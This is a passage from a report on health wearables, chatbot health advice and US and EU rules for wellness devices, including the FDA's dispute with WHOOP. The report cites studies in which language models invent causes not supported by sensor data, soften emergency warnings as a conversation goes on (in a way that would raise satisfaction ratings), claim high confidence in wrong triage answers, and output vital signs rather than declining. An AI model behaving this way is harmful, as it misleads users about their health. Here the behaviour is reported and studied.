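A developer can prevent some of this by having ordinary software check whether a change is larger than the noise before the language model writes anything. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested such a system in *AskWearables*. One model turns the user's question into a query without seeing the data, and fixed code computes the answer. The code compares each reading with the person's last 28 valid days and reports a trend only when it stands out clearly from the scatter. The chatbot then receives a short summary with warnings about problems such as missing days.

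Across nine models and 100 questions about synthetic data, this system was 14 percentage points more accurate than chatbots that read the whole record. About half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded runs that hit a length limit and one question whose answer key followed their system's own rule. On questions from earlier research, the system declined more of the out-of-scope questions (84% compared with 48%) but got fewer of the answerable ones right (50% compared with 56%).

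### Explanations that go beyond the data

People often want to know why a reading changed, and a wearable rarely records the reason. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models explain unusual days, such as those with little sleep or activity, in the phone and wearable records of US college students. The researchers scored each of the 14,922 explanations for claims that the data could not support.

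The models usually described the unusual reading correctly but routinely attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Instructing them to stay within the evidence and note any gaps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. All three models were small, so the leading ones may do better. The finding about extra data still casts doubt on companies' promises that users will get better answers by connecting more sources.

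### The main services in late 2026

OpenAI first offered a dedicated health space in ChatGPT to a limited group of users (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). In July 2026, it extended the service to US adults on free and paid plans (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. If they give permission, ChatGPT can use this information in any conversation, including one about where to eat.

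Data from WHOOP bands, Oura rings and Garmin watches reaches ChatGPT through Apple Health, according to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. Some of the makers' own scores may not transfer, and some figures may differ from those in the makers' apps. An owner could therefore see two different figures for the same measurement and not know which is more accurate.

ChatGPT can also send users an update when it detects a new trend in their Apple Health data. This makes it an alert system, with the same risks of false alarms and false reassurance as Apple's hypertension feature. Neither the launch post nor the help page gives an error rate for these updates. OpenAI describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately.

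Google, which makes Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches, built its health coach on its Gemini models. In *How we are building the personal health coach*, Patel and Thng (2025) explain that the coach checks whether recent data is available, chooses suitable measurements and compares them with the user's baseline and with population statistics. In May 2026, Google took the coach out of preview and began selling it worldwide as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription (Google, 2026). The coach can use medical records and data on exercise, sleep, food, menstrual cycles and the weather. Each day it suggests what to focus on, based partly on the user's readiness.

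Patel and Thng's post is labelled "Not a medical device". Google's *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* says that the coach is for general wellness and information, and that Fitbit is not intended to use medical records to diagnose or monitor any disease. Heydari and colleagues list the digital coaches or advisers from WHOOP and Oura among early consumer uses of language models.

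Such statements affect a product's legal status, but they do not help a user decide whether last night's deep sleep figure is right. The marketing can also give the opposite impression. In Google's launch announcement, the basketball player Stephen Curry, who advises the company, says of deciding whether to train hard or rest, "there's an objective number that can tell you".

### Tests with wearable data

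Heydari and colleagues' personal health agent is a research system, separate from Google's product. It combines three language-model programs. One writes and runs code to analyse the user's data, another supplies medical knowledge, and a third coaches the user. A coordinator selects which of them should handle each question. All of them used Gemini 2.0, now an old model.

The first test measured how well the data program planned an analysis for open questions such as "Am I getting more fit recently?" Its plans scored 76%, compared with 54% for the same model without the added structure. The largest difference was in checking whether there was enough data to answer, where the plain model scored 5% and the data program 67%. The added structure therefore fixed much of the problem, but the program still lost a third of the marks for a check that should come before any advice.

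The researchers tested the whole system on 50 profiles built from real people's Fitbit data, blood tests and questionnaires. Another Gemini model played each person in conversations with the new system and two simpler ones. Twenty wearable users and five health experts then read the transcripts. The users ranked the new system first 49% of the time, compared with 25% and 26% for the others. The experts saw a wider gap and rated its overall quality at 85%, against 71% and 65%. This difference between the groups suggests that ordinary users miss some faults that experts notice. No real person received the advice, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have followed it or benefited.

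*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) compares two of the study's own systems with a commercial service it calls "GPT Health", presumably OpenAI's. Physicians and medical students rated the sleep advice from all three on 30 cases, with access to the wearable records. The two physicians gave GPT Health an average of 3.8 out of 5 for data accuracy, meaning that its statements matched the record, and gave the other systems 4.8 and 4.7. All three scored close to the maximum for safety. The test was small, and the developers were comparing their own systems with a rival. Accuracy was also judged only against the wearable record, so advice that repeated a watch's error would still be rated as accurate.

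### A wearable assistant for lower-income countries

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardian Angel, a system that uses a language model to estimate the wearer's vital signs. It consists of a screenless wristband, made from about $13 worth of parts, and a WhatsApp chatbot. The band records for four seconds at a time. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, receives the raw signals with an instruction to return the heart rate and blood oxygen "you think it represents".

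The researchers tested this on 1,003 recordings from 22 healthy people. A conventional program rejected poor signals and gave a result for 70% of the recordings. The language model gave one for all of them, although the prompt allowed it to answer "N/A". Its average heart rate error was 12 beats per minute, compared with 22 for the conventional program, but that program is a weak baseline and an error of 12 is still large. Four seconds contain only about five heartbeats at rest, so miscounting one changes the result by 15 beats per minute.

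The average blood oxygen error was 1.4 percentage points, but healthy people's readings vary so little that this is weak evidence of accuracy. The model correctly identified whether people were sitting, walking or running 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Ahsan and colleagues argue that the complete coverage is an advantage because gaps in the record can undermine users' trust. The strict radar software, by contrast, gave no heart rate when the signal was poor. Guardian Angel users cannot tell which readings came from a clean signal and which the conventional program would have rejected.

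Twenty university students in Pakistan then wore the band for four days. On a five-point scale, their average rating of their own understanding of health data rose from 3.05 to 3.60, and their awareness of their heart rate rose from 2.15 to 3.85. Their rating for changes in behaviour rose only from 2.90 to 3.00. The study had no control group, and nobody tested whether the students interpreted their readings correctly. The system sent each student about 25 recommendations a day, more than eight times the rate planned for HeartSteps. Four days is too short to see whether the students would have stopped reading them.

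One student was shocked by high heart rate readings and concluded, "My judgment is quite wrong". The band's readings were off by an average of 12 beats per minute, so the student's judgement may sometimes have been more accurate. The students were also young and comfortable with technology, unlike many of the people the system is meant for. The researchers plan a second study of 60 people with a wider range of ages and levels of literacy.

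### Tests with general medical questions

Much of the evidence on health chatbots does not involve sensors. The best-known experiment with the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), though it used models from 2024. About 1,300 people in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they normally would.

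The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the model needed. A connected watch or medical record could supply some of those details, but users would still have to describe their symptoms.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects the models to improve but argues that the real test is their performance in real-world triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark, gives a reason for this concern, citing a poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional.

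It also cites a test of the first version of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced that figure to four written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 answers, and 28 of those concerned asthma. On the basic versions of all 60 cases in the test, the chatbot was right 80% of the time.

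Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the four emergencies. With the original exam-style instructions, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, 50% of answers were not urgent enough, but all of those still recommended prompt care, typically the same day. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the share fell to 21%. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would fail a real patient. However, the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and no members of the public took part, so the study does not repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment.

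Half the cases included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results, and the models' free answers were more accurate on these (85%) than on cases with symptoms alone (73%). When measurements were present, the models were more than twice as likely to overstate the urgency as to understate it. All the measurements were correct, but if models respond as strongly to a false reading from a watch, they could send healthy people to a doctor.

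### Whether a conversation helps people judge a reading

A chatbot can ask about things no sensor measures. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of free answers included a question to the patient, and 60% recommended more urgent care under conditions that the patient should check or report. A chatbot could ask about heart failure before recommending more water, or ask whether someone with a low sleep score goes to bed late or lies awake. If it had a list of the 68-year-old's medicines, it could warn her that a beta blocker distorts the fitness estimate. Users can also ask how a watch calculated a number, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that they should not count on the model to mention its limits without being asked.

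A chatbot's health advice can become less safe as a conversation goes on. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test health chatbots for services in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed away from their warnings later in the conversation. This behaviour would have raised user satisfaction ratings. The developers corrected the faults before releasing or expanding the services.

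A chatbot's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. They reported high confidence 96% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

Heydari and colleagues found that people can trust a chatbot's answers more even when the answers don't match the user's data more closely. Seventeen people rated answers from a specialised program and a plain model to health questions that included details such as age or a chronic illness. They rated the specialised program's answers trustworthy 97% of the time, compared with 39% for the plain model, but slightly less well grounded in the user's data (96% compared with 99%). The specialised program did better on personalisation and on the credibility of its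 citations, and both may have made its answers more convincing.

An explanation can also make a wrong reading easier to believe. In the experiment with false REM sleep figures, the researchers first gave students a short lesson on why REM sleep matters. A chatbot can add such a lesson to every morning's score and tailor it to the user's age, job and plans for the day. None of these studies measured whether people act on a wrong reading more often when a chatbot explains it, so the size of this risk is unknown.

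Talking with a chatbot is most likely to help when the user knows something relevant to the reading. For example, if a watch overestimates blood oxygen, the chatbot may still find out that something is wrong by asking about breathlessness. But users can't check a deep sleep reading from memory, so when a watch underestimates deep sleep, the most useful thing the chatbot can do is explain that watches measure it poorly.

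## The WHOOP blood pressure dispute and the legal line between wellness advice and a medical device

A company that sells a health product as a wellness tool often does not have to prove to a regulator that it works. In July 2025, the FDA told the fitness company WHOOP that this did not apply to a wristband feature that estimates blood pressure. Less than six months later, the agency changed its policy, and WHOOP still sells the feature. The new policy restricts the information such a product may give its users.

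A product's legal status in the US depends largely on its intended use, the purpose its maker states or implies. If the maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, it is a medical device. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded software from this definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate "general wellness products", low-risk products meant only to support a healthy lifestyle.

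### A blood pressure estimate every morning

The FDA treated WHOOP's screenless band as a general wellness product until May 2025, when the company introduced Blood Pressure Insights, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025). The feature came with a new band, the WHOOP MG. "MG" stands for "medical grade", according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

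Members first calibrate the feature with readings from an ordinary blood pressure cuff. While they sleep, the band uses photoplethysmography to record their heart rate, its variability and the shape of each pulse. Each morning, software uses these signals to estimate systolic and diastolic pressure. WHOOP trained the software on more than 32,000 nights of data from over 11,000 members and checked its results against cuff readings. WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights* explains that the app shows a range because the true value may be higher or lower. Neither account gives an average error or limits of agreement.

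Calibration makes accuracy harder to judge. Most people's average blood pressure changes little from week to week, so a band could look accurate just by repeating the calibration reading. As with blood oxygen, a better test is whether the estimate follows a real change, for example after someone stops taking blood pressure medicine.

### The FDA's warning letter

FDA officials met WHOOP twice in May 2025 and told the company that its blood pressure feature was a medical device. WHOOP disagreed and kept selling it. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). On this view, a company that provides the estimate intends it for diagnosis, however it labels the product.

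The FDA also relied on the company's earlier website claim of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and on the app's design, which placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The agency had previously cleared other blood pressure monitors as medical devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension. It gave little weight to WHOOP's disclaimers because it had evidence of people using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but the agency did not say how many.

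The FDA also argued that the band could give someone with hypertension falsely low readings, leading them to conclude that their blood pressure was normal. If a doctor then measured it as high, both of them might blame white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure that happens only in a clinic. The person could go untreated and later have a stroke or heart attack. This false reassurance is worse than that of a missed alert, because the person has a reading that seems to contradict the doctor's.

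### WHOOP's refusal and a wider warning

On 4 August, WHOOP told the FDA that it would neither withdraw the feature nor submit it for review. WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* argues that the Cures Act excludes the feature because its purpose is to help members understand how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress, recovery and exercise. WHOOP also requires every member to acknowledge that the feature is not a medical device.

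The company added that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The warning letter cites no accuracy test. But the FDA examines a device's accuracy when a company applies for clearance, and WHOOP had not applied.

Refusals like this are rare. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told The Boston Globe that WHOOP was "playing with fire". The genetic testing company 23andMe had backed down after a similar letter in 2013. WHOOP had some reason to expect a better result, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wanted every American to be using a wearable within four years. WHOOP's letter quoted his promise to remove regulatory barriers.

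The FDA nevertheless extended its warning to all brands on 16 September, five days after it cleared Apple's hypertension notification. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), it told the public to avoid any watch or ring feature that estimated blood pressure without its authorisation. It said these features were not low risk and did not qualify as general wellness products. One danger it listed was that people who relied too much on alerts might delay treatment for serious symptoms. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) noted the conflict between these warnings and Kennedy's enthusiasm for wearables.

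### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA reversed its position on 6 January 2026. Its *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of a wrist-worn product for assessing activity and recovery, closely resembling WHOOP's band, that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure. The agency now considers such a product low risk, provided its maker has validated the blood pressure values.

A product that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or similar measurements can qualify if it meets six conditions:

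- It does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
- It uses no technology, such as a laser, that could be unsafe without specific regulation.
- Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- It does not prompt or guide any specific clinical action.
- Any values that look like clinical measurements have been through validation.

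A product loses its wellness status if its advertising, labelling or app names a disease or diagnostic threshold, recommends a specific clinical action, or offers guidance on treatment. It also loses that status if its maker says it is meant to screen for or monitor a disease, or claims that it is clinically accurate.

In July, the FDA had called blood pressure estimation risky because a wrong reading could delay treatment. The January guidance defines risk mainly by the technology. In an example about exercise tracking, the FDA accepts that inaccuracy is a risk but still classifies the software as low risk because the company makes no medical claims. The FDA also classifies a portable blood oxygen monitor for hikers as low risk. At high altitude, a hiker's oxygen can fall into the range where Jiang and colleagues found that an Apple Watch usually read too high. That error would be just as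 dangerous if the company made no medical claims.

The new guidance also still recommends considering whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type, a recommendation the agency had used against WHOOP. The FDA regulates blood pressure monitors, but it does not explain why this no longer counts against a wristband.

### Validated values without a claim of clinical accuracy

The guidance requires a maker to validate values that look clinical but forbids it to advertise clinical accuracy. The two rules are compatible because a maker can check its readings without promising customers that they are clinically accurate. A company that makes that promise about a band invites people to adjust their medicine based on its readings.

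But together, the rules can leave users with too little information. The FDA accepts a manufacturer's own testing as validation. It sets no maximum error, does not specify who should be tested, and does not require the maker to publish the results. A maker could therefore test its band on healthy 30-year-olds and sell it to 75-year-olds. It might also hesitate to print an error figure, in case the FDA interpreted a comparison with a medical cuff as a claim of clinical accuracy.

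Users need that figure. Suppose a band's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. If it estimates someone's systolic pressure at 128, the true value has about a 40% chance of being 130 or more, the cutoff in Apple's study. If it estimates 120, the chance is about 11%. Both probabilities ignore how common each blood pressure is. A displayed range, such as WHOOP's, conveys some of this uncertainty only if the user knows how often the true value falls inside it.

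The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective. A buyer could easily assume otherwise after reading that the FDA had dropped its case against a product.

### The closeout letter of June 2026

The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, ended the case. The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against Blood Pressure Insights "as modified", citing the updated guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. The decision does not cover WHOOP's other features or any later changes to this one.

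WHOOP told MedTech Dive that one of its changes was to move the boundaries on the gauge so that nobody would think the app was classifying blood pressure clinically. The company told Fierce Biotech that its changes were "purely visual" (*FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*), but they may still affect what people conclude. If a gauge's colours don't change at clinical cutoffs, it doesn't show people whether their estimate is in the range for hypertension, and someone could mistake its green zone for a medical all-clear.

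The FDA did not accept WHOOP's legal argument that the feature is not a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the Cures Act excludes some wellness software from the definition of a device, while for other low-risk products, including all hardware, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. In the closeout letter, the FDA promises only not to enforce them. It could withdraw that promise by changing its guidance again, whereas removing the exclusion in the Cures Act would take a new law.

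### What the app may tell its user

When a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use, a wellness product may tell the user that evaluation by a health professional might help. But the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. The product also must not send continuing alerts meant to manage a disease. The table applies these rules to some invented messages.

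| Message | Probable status |
|---|---|
| "This morning's estimate is 142/88." | Allowed if the maker has validated the values |
| "Your blood pressure has risen this month, while your sleep has got shorter." | Allowed |
| "Your readings are outside the wellness range. It may help to see a health professional." | Allowed |
| "Your readings are abnormal." | Not allowed |
| "Your readings are above 130/80, the threshold for hypertension." | Not allowed |
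| "Take cuff readings for a week and show them to your doctor." | Probably not allowed |

Apple's cleared notification does almost the reverse, because it names possible hypertension and recommends a week of cuff readings but gives no estimate.

The guidance leaves other design details unclear. Karow (2026) points out in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA did not settle whether an app may use colour coding, although it had objected to WHOOP's gauge. Karow, a consultant to medical device companies, finds the objection absurd because many fitness products use traffic-light colours. But users can take a green blood pressure reading to mean that nothing is wrong, whereas a green heart rate zone shows runners how hard they are working.

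### Does intended use predict what people do with a number?

Karow also argues that the "inherently associated" test is too broad because it would make bathroom scales medical devices, since weight is associated with obesity. This is a good objection to the FDA's legal theory, but it does not address the argument about risk. People can see and feel a large change in weight, and ordinary scales measure it well. People usually cannot feel hypertension, so they would not notice if a band's readings were too low.

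Karow is equally sceptical about the FDA's evidence of misuse, since the agency did not disclose how many people it had found or how it found them. She asks what harm there is in someone with hypertension getting an idea of their blood pressure, if a warning sign will probably lead them to a proper test. A high reading may do that, but the harm the FDA described comes from falsely low readings, which give no warning.

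A maker's intended use is a poor guide to how a particular person will use a device. A 25-year-old rower might use the blood pressure estimate to judge her recovery from training. A 68-year-old woman who takes tablets for hypertension has a more obvious reason to check it. WHOOP tells both of them in its disclaimer never to change or delay medical care because of the estimate. The older woman can accept the disclaimer when she sets up the app and still skip her cuff reading on a morning when the band shows 118/74.

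WHOOP's marketing also undermined its disclaimers. Karow criticises the company for putting blood pressure in its highest membership tier alongside heart features that the FDA had cleared, because this implied that the features were all of the same kind. WHOOP's undated page *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery* lists the estimates among the tier's "medical-grade" insights. On the same page, WHOOP acknowledges that nobody outside the company had validated them. The January guidance deals with this problem fairly well, because a product can lose its wellness status if its advertising implies medical quality.

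Neither side has published data on how members use the feature. WHOOP could ask them whether they have hypertension and whether they now use a cuff less often. The new policy makes it harder for the FDA to find out, because makers of wellness products do not have to report injuries and malfunctions to the agency, as makers of medical devices must.

A maker could reduce the risk by asking about diagnoses and medicines during setup. The guidance might not permit this, because mentioning a specific disease in the app can disqualify a product. But another FDA example describes a glucose sensor that people with diabetes are told not to use. The agency accepts the sensor's purpose as general wellness and excludes it only because its tiny needles pierce the skin, so warnings about who should not use a product seem acceptable.

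### Does vague wording prevent alarm?

Cautious wording is defensible. The experiments with false sleep scores suggest that a bad result can make people feel worse even when it is wrong, and the word "hypertension" could have a similar effect. A wellness band may also be too inaccurate to justify naming a disease. But the FDA cites no study of whether people find the vaguer message less alarming. Someone told only that they may need a professional evaluation could imagine something worse than high blood pressure.

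The vague message also omits the most useful next step. Suppose a home cuff reading is worth taking if the probability of hypertension is at least 5%, but a doctor's appointment is worth making only if it is at least 30%. A woman whose probability is 20% should take cuff readings first. The permitted notification instead suggests seeing a health professional, the step with the higher threshold, because advice to measure her blood pressure at home for a week might count as prompting a specific clinical action.

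Very high readings are a harder case. An app that estimates 190/125 is not allowed to describe the reading as abnormal, so its notification could be as mild as one for a reading only slightly outside the range. If the estimate is right, the user may need care that day. Karow had called for clear guidance on how products should handle such readings, but the FDA has not provided it.

A doctor may also find a vague notification unhelpful. Boxall (2026) used Google's health features for several weeks and reported in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* that they could be useless in a conversation with a professional. This is one journalist's experience, but McDonagh and colleagues made a similar complaint about hypertension alerts without readings. WHOOP's feature at least gives the doctor a record of estimates, though these can't replace cuff readings.

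Chatbots make the restrictions easier to get around. A user can ask one whether 142/88 is high, and it will probably mention hypertension and the threshold that the band's maker had to leave out. If the maker supplies the chatbot as part of the product, its answers could count as product functions, and the product could lose its wellness status. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI products. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, but the request concerns products that already count as devices.

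### Rule 11 in the European Union

European law also depends on the maker's purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. Its preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. In 2012, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a system that recorded electrical activity in the brain but was not intended by its maker for medical use. The court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA's original argument that a measurement can be medical by nature would be hard to make under that ruling.

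The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators, revised its guidance on software in 2025. Under that guidance, software counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, does more than store, transmit or search data, and works for the benefit of individual patients. A program that uses motion detectors to predict a particular resident's infections would probably meet all three conditions, but a chart of the resident's daily steps, sold to encourage walking, would not.

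Rule 11 of the regulation then determines the risk class.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Providing information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring bodily processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
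| Any other medical purpose | I |

Most makers of Class I software declare their own compliance, but from Class IIa upwards an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product. Rule 11 leaves little software in Class I, because most medical software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A company could therefore avoid the regulation entirely by selling blood pressure estimates for sports recovery, but would need an outside assessment to sell the same estimates for detecting hypertension. As in the US, companies benefit from being vague about what their estimates mean.

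The class also matters under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act treats an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Its maker then has extra duties on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Software in Class IIa or above would usually be high-risk under this rule, but wellness software and most Class I software would not. The timetable and some of these duties are changing. Wery (2026) explains in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone parts of the act and remove overlapping regulation.

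The EU is also revising the Medical Device Regulation. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of certain devices and abolishing fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. National health ministers agreed their own position on 8 December 2026 but did not support ending recertification completely, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland.

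Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the current Rule 11 remains in force. If the reform moved some advisory software from Class IIa to Class I, most of it would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk under the AI Act as adopted. That would make it cheaper for a company to state a medical purpose openly, but the company alone would judge whether its evidence was good enough.

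### A Class I home monitor in the UK

Great Britain did not adopt Rule 11, and its rules still allow more software into Class I. One example is MySense, which monitors everyday activity at home and alerts care teams to changes in routine that may indicate a growing risk. An optional wearable adds fall detection and emergency alerts. Promotional text in Futurescot describes MySense as a Class I medical device with a UKCA mark, the British mark of conformity.

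MySense's maker thus accepts medical device status, whereas WHOOP resisted it. But a Class I mark usually rests on the maker's own declaration, and a care team cannot learn from it how many alerts are false or how many declines the system misses. The text also presents MySense as a way to reduce unplanned hospital admissions, although the Whole System Demonstrator trial did not find convincing evidence that telecare does this. In the EU, the same system might belong in Class IIa if care teams used its alerts to decide on diagnosis or treatment, and a notified body would then have to examine the evidence behind it.

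## How users judge a sensor they cannot check, and what the interface can tell them

Buyers cannot learn a sensor's error rate from a Class I mark or a wellness disclaimer, so they look for other signs of quality. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health wearables for at least four months. Participants judged their devices by price, brand, busy charts, comfort, and whether the readings matched how they felt.

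### Judging by what is visible

When choosing a device, people took a high price or a famous brand as a sign of careful engineering. One participant compared two devices with similar screens and bought the one that cost about four times as much, because "Something that cheap can't really measure accurately". Once people owned a device, they noticed how active it seemed. Another participant suspected that the data on a screen showing only a heart rate might be fake, and preferred a device with curves and charts despite being unable to explain them. Frequent updates and the label "AI" also made devices seem more capable.

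A device can update every second and still be wrong. Meng and colleagues use the term "observability gap" for the mismatch between what users can see and what they would need to know, such as the sensor's error rate or how much data is missing.

Some of the clues people use to judge a sensor are better than others. Repeated disconnections made one participant doubt a device, and disconnections can leave gaps in the data. Comfort may be misleading. One participant thought a device that felt tight was badly made, but a looser strap can make the readings worse.

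Over time, participants also compared readings with how they felt. One believed a high reading after exercise because it came with a pounding heart. This is a sensible check for heart rate but useless for high blood pressure, which people rarely feel. The check may be circular for sleep. One participant believed a poor sleep score only on days when they felt tired, but in the experiments with false scores, being shown a poor score made people with insomnia feel sleepier.

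People can also draw doubtful conclusions from experience. One participant decided that a device was accurate during running but less so while sitting. The Withings wristband showed the opposite pattern in the laboratory, with smaller heart rate errors at rest. The participant's device may behave differently from the Withings, but the participant had no way to check.

The interviews relied on people's memories, all took place in one country, and half the participants had no more than a primary school education. Meng and colleagues did not test the devices, so they cannot say how often these clues misled anyone.

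### Trust, alerts and silence

Few people could understand how every device they own works, so they rely on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain that people can misuse automation by relying on it in situations it cannot handle, or disuse it by rejecting it when it would help. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. The same watch may deserve a lot of trust for measuring resting heart rate but very little for measuring deep sleep.

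Researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms should make people slower to act on alerts, and missed events should make them less willing to carry on as normal without one.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge did so in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. Some students had no help. Others heard a voice alert that was either always right or right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect. The detection score in the table measures how well students distinguished real failures from safe readings.

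| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to report a failure | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. They responded at once when the alert sounded. Students whose aid gave false alarms were slow to respond even to correct alerts, probably because they checked the gauge first. These students did worse than those with no aid.

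The false alarms also made students less willing to rely on silence. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they controlled the joystick worse during silence than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The interruptions themselves may also have worsened their control, since this aid interrupted them 72 times, compared with 8 for the aid prone to misses. Each group had only eight students.

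The students learned about misses because the screen flashed red or green after every trial to show whether their response was right. A watch owner with undetected hypertension gets no such feedback, so misses may never reduce her trust that no alert means no problem.

People who cannot check alarms are also more likely to respond to nearly all of them in the same way. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check the alarms, most followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. In every version of the task, some participants also treated nearly every silence as an all-clear, including in one version where silence was right only 41% of the time. For comparison, an older Apple Watch wearer who gets no hypertension alert has about a 66% chance of not having hypertension.

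### The 70% estimate

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 how inaccurate an aid can be before people do better without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid significantly improved performance, worsened it or made no difference. They fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

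Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate a warning system for air traffic controllers should be. They used effect sizes instead of a simple score and found a crossover at 65%, with a much wider confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

The evidence of harm is weak. People did worse with an aid in only two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues used. The same research group ran both, and one appears to be the published version of the student experiment above.

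The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure for home sensors. Both of the students' imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, but they had quite different effects. The percentage is even less informative when a condition is rare. The invented bed sensor from the start of the report classified 89.5% of nights correctly, far above the supposed cutoff, but seven in ten of its messages were wrong. A sensor that never sent a message would have been right on 95% of nights. Positive predictive value would be more useful to a designer, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between it and an aid's benefit, so they could not suggest a cutoff for it.

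People in all these studies could see the information behind the alert, but at home they often cannot. A sensor that is right less than 70% of the time might therefore still help, because its owner would otherwise know nothing, and a more accurate one might do harm, because she cannot catch its mistakes. The advice threshold is a better guide than the 70% figure because it accounts for what the message recommends.

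### Experiments with older adults

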